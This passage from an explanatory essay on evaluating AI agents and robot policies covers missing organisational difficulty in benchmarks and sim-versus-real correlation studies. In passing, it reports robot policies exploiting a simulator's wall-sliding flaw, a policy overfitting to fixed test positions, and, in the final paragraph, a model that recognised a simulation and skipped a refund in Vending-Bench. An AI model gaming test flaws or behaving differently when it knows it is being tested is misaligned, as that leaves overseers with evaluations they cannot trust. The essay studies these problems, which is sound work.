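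Of the 43 benchmarks, GDPval covers the widest range of work, with tasks in nearly half of the broad fields, while SWE-bench has tasks in only 13% of them. But a benchmark counts as covering a field if it contains even one relevant task. A single legal question is enough to cover law, though it would be weak evidence that an agent could work for a law firm.

### Work inside an organisation

Even a test drawn from the right occupation may leave out much of what makes the job difficult. In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) describe an employee who, after a company merger, has to work out when some colleagues' service officially began. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several former employees. Some sources contradict each other, some information is confidential, and there is a deadline.

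Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty, as distinct from the technical difficulty of the task. It can come from scattered information, deadlines, conflicting interests, changing circumstances, dependence on other people's work or the need for someone's permission. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, included any of these six conditions, according to their papers. Just four had coworkers who held knowledge that the agent needed.

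GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none of the six conditions, because the agent works alone and receives the relevant materials at the start. Vending-Bench 2 includes three, but has no managers or colleagues. A third of the benchmarks published in 2026 include at least one of the conditions, compared with one of the 49 published before 2023.

On τ²-bench, agents succeed substantially less often when they have to guide a customer through a task than when they can do everything themselves. This is some evidence that organisational demands can lower scores, but it does not show that they change which agents do best. Barres and colleagues treat technical and organisational ability as distinct, but they studied what benchmarks contain and have no data on how agents perform inside companies.

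Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which builds benchmarks and would benefit from demand for new ones. One of them is also τ²-bench's first author. The test they propose includes an organisation, so it would need managers and colleagues, and developers would probably have language models play them. Those models could be as unrealistically polite and forthcoming as the simulated customers.

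## Robot simulators measured against real robots

Robotics researchers can quantify how well a simulator predicts reality by having a robot perform the same task in a real room and in a digital copy of that room. The studies of web agents did not compare live sites with their copies in this way.

### The sim-versus-real correlation coefficient

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine policies for a small wheeled robot. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Each policy had to drive the robot past cardboard obstacles and stop within 20 centimetres of a given point. The team worked in four steps:

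1. They scanned the room with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator that also hosts a navigation competition.
2. They ran every policy on the same routes in the real room and in the copy. With three obstacle layouts, five routes per layout and three attempts at each route, this came to 810 runs.
3. They gave each policy two scores, its average in simulation and its average in reality.
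4. They calculated the correlation between the two scores across the nine policies.

The result is the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient. If *x* is a policy's simulated score, *y* is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, the formula is:

coefficient = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

A value near 1 means policies that score higher in simulation also do better on the real robot, while a value near 0 means the simulated scores don't help anyone choose between policies.

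The next table gives invented success rates for four policies on a real robot and in two simulators.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 70% | 35% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 30% | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 25% | 60% |

Simulator X understates every policy's success rate by at least 25 points, but it ranks all four policies correctly, and its coefficient is 1,200 / √(750 × 2,000), or 0.98. Simulator Y gets the average success rate exactly right, but its coefficient is only 300 / √(250 × 2,000), or 0.42. Someone who relied on Simulator Y would choose policy C, which fails half the time on the real robot.

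### Sliding along walls

With settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For path efficiency, which gives a successful run less credit the further the robot strays from the shortest route, the correlation was 0.603.

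One cause was a flaw in the simulator. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall and kept going, whereas the real robot stops when it touches something. The policies were trained by trial and error, so some learned to cut corners by sliding. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line, which made the robot appear to take a shortcut through the wall.

Kadian and colleagues then tested the same policies in the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The simulator predicted real performance best with sliding off and no random error. The original settings also had no random error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. The coefficient rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for path efficiency. Of the 36 pairs of policies, the simulator ranked five in the wrong order by path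 efficiency, down from nine.

Here are the path efficiency scores of four of the nine policies.

| Policy's main sensor | Sliding allowed in training | Original simulator | Adjusted simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor | No | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | Yes | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera | Yes | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Colour camera | No | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

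The best policy ranked first in both versions of the simulator, but in the original it was only 0.01 ahead of two policies that did much worse on the real robot.

Real robots make random errors, but adding random errors to the simulator did not improve its predictions. The team suspects that the simulated errors didn't match the real ones. They argue that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts, not by how real it looks.

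The improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team picked the best of 22 combinations of settings for these nine policies in this one room and did not check the choice on other policies. With only nine policies, an observed coefficient of 0.844 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. However, the only change was to switch off sliding, which has a clear physical justification, so it should hold up better than a change chosen only because it raised the coefficient.

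The payoff is speed. The real runs took 40.5 hours with a person watching, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

### SIMPLER and robot arms

Robot arms are harder to simulate because they grip and move things. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes meant to be just "realistic enough" for scores in simulation to track scores on real robots. The team replayed recorded movements of a real arm in the simulator and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a can that the real one had picked up. The team also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the simulated objects and arm to the real ones.

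For six policies on a Google robot, the coefficient averaged 0.924 over three groups of tasks. This high average was easier to achieve because three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, including the very beginning. Almost any simulator should give a barely trained model a lower score than a finished one.

A test of the robot arm's colours is more convincing because the team had a prediction from simulation before they ran the real trials. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the arm's colours, while one called RT-1-X was less so. The team then covered the real arm in several kinds of wrapping paper and found the same difference.

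Li and colleagues also introduced a second measure, because a correlation can change a lot when all the policies are about equally good. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest gap in real performance. They then average these gaps across all the policies. In the invented example, Simulator Y wrongly ranks C above A and B. The largest gaps are 40 points for A, 20 for B, 40 for C and none for D, an average of 25. Simulator X scores a perfect 0. SIMPLER averaged 5.6 points, so most of its ranking mistakes involved policies of similar quality.

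SIMPLER predicted the real-world performance of later policies less well. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that Open-π0 did very badly at putting an aubergine in a sink in simulation but usually succeeded in the real world. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's results do not correlate strongly with real-world results for recent general-purpose policies. SIMPLER also can't test policies that use a wrist camera, as most of these now do. Three members of the PolaRiS team had helped to build SIMPLER, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

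### Scenes reconstructed from video

PolaRiS turns a few minutes of video of a real place into a simulated scene in under an hour. Across six scenes, its scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with scores from real robots, and the lowest correlation was 0.81. Jain and colleagues first had to train each policy briefly on simulated images from other scenes, so the simulator tests a slightly altered version of each policy. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, but too much training lowered it again.

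Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark that does not copy real scenes. The same policies ranged from poor to good on real robots.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason such scores can mislead. In six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, the object the robot has to pick up is always in the same place. Two policies each succeeded about 98% of the time on this part. When the researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres, to places where another policy usually succeeded, one succeeded 89.5% of the time and the other 22.1%. Like some of the models on ConceptARC, the weaker policy had apparently found a method that worked only on the test's own examples.

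Other teams have built simulated scenes and compared them with reality. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) is a large collection of virtual environments, *WorldComposer* (2026) generates scenes that resemble real ones, and *H2RBench* (2026) tests methods for training robots on human demonstrations.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. It learns this from video, so nobody has to build the objects or program the physics.

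In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the company's video generator to simulate robots and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The two world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy and so overestimated success, although that comparison covered only three policies with five real attempts per task.

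World models also allow tests that would be dangerous with a real robot. When a policy in DeepMind's simulation was told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. The team reproduced this unsafe behaviour on the real robot, using props. But the simulated episodes last only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere.

*PlayWorld* (2026) trains its world model on a robot's unsupervised play. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has the highest correlation of the group, but its task was easier. It received the full sequence of movements each policy had made and only had to predict their results, so the policies never had to react to the simulated scene.

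| Source | Type of simulator | Comparison with reality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hand-built scenes | 6 policies | 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues | Scenes from video | 6 scenes | 0.90 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Virtual environments | 752 real attempts to pick things up | 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | Generated scenes | 4 policies, 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *H2RBench* | Simulated tasks | 4 training methods, 4 tasks | 0.97 and 0.89 |
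| *PlayWorld* | World model | 20 real attempts per policy | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

All these figures come from the simulators' own developers. The *WorldComposer* and *H2RBench* figures also pool several tasks, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some tasks are easy in both settings.

### Cases where the ranking failed

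*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, with a standard procedure for resetting the real scenes. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of nine policies on both. The rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.58 by success rate and only 0.18 by how far the robots typically got before failing or finishing. InternVLA-A1 had the second-highest success rate on the real tasks but tied for seventh in simulation.

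Some of the disagreement about success is due to chance, because eight of the nine policies succeeded in fewer than 5% of real attempts, and only about five successes separated second place from joint sixth. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 0.18, because even a failed attempt counts towards the progress score. But only six tasks appear in both sets, so the rankings may differ partly because the policies were doing different tasks.

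Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, found that the robot policies that did best in simulation did worst in a real home. They used a later Habitat benchmark, in which a robot has to find an object such as a couch, to test four versions of a policy that uses a single neural network to turn camera images into movements. In a simulated copy of the home, the versions succeeded 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. In the home itself, they succeeded 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from just ten runs, but the pattern makes sense because developers had fitted the versions with higher simulated scores more closely to the simulator's images and camera.

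A simulator can rank systems correctly without showing how much their performance will differ in the real world. The same researchers tested three kinds of navigation system on a large simulated benchmark and in six real homes. The systems' success rates were 81%, 78% and 77% in simulation. In the homes, the rates were 90%, 80% and 23%, respectively.

### Applying the method to software agents

A shop could use the same basic design to check its simulated customers, by having several agents serve both simulated and real customers and then correlating the agents' scores with each group. The earlier studies of simulated customers couldn't do this because each tested only one agent with people.

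The shop could still pick the best agent using a simulator that understates every agent's success rate equally. But to decide whether any agent is good enough to issue refunds unsupervised, it needs accurate success rates, which a high correlation between simulated and real results doesn't guarantee.

The shop could also copy the tuning step, adjusting how much its simulated customers reveal, or how often they change their minds, until the simulated scores track the real ones. Kadian and colleagues would make these adjustments to improve prediction, whereas the researchers who told GPT-5-mini to act more like real customers were aiming for resemblance. Because the method doesn't require a test to look like the job, researchers could put ARC scores in place of the simulated ones and calculate the same coefficient against success at real refunds.

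The real-world half of the experiment is much harder to repeat with people. After each run, Kadian's robot went to its next starting point with no memory of what it had just done. A customer who has received a refund for a broken cup won't repeat the request with eight more agents. The shop could assign customers to agents at random, but it would need many customers to average out the differences between them, and the agents' mistakes would cost money.

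A simulator tuned to today's agents may also be less accurate for later ones, as SIMPLER's record with newer policies suggests. A new model may exploit a flaw that earlier models never did, or behave differently because it recognises the simulation, as Fable 5 did when it skipped a refund in Vending-Bench. To guard against this, the shop could tune its simulator on older agents and test it on newer ones. It would still need fresh trials with real customers for each new generation of models.
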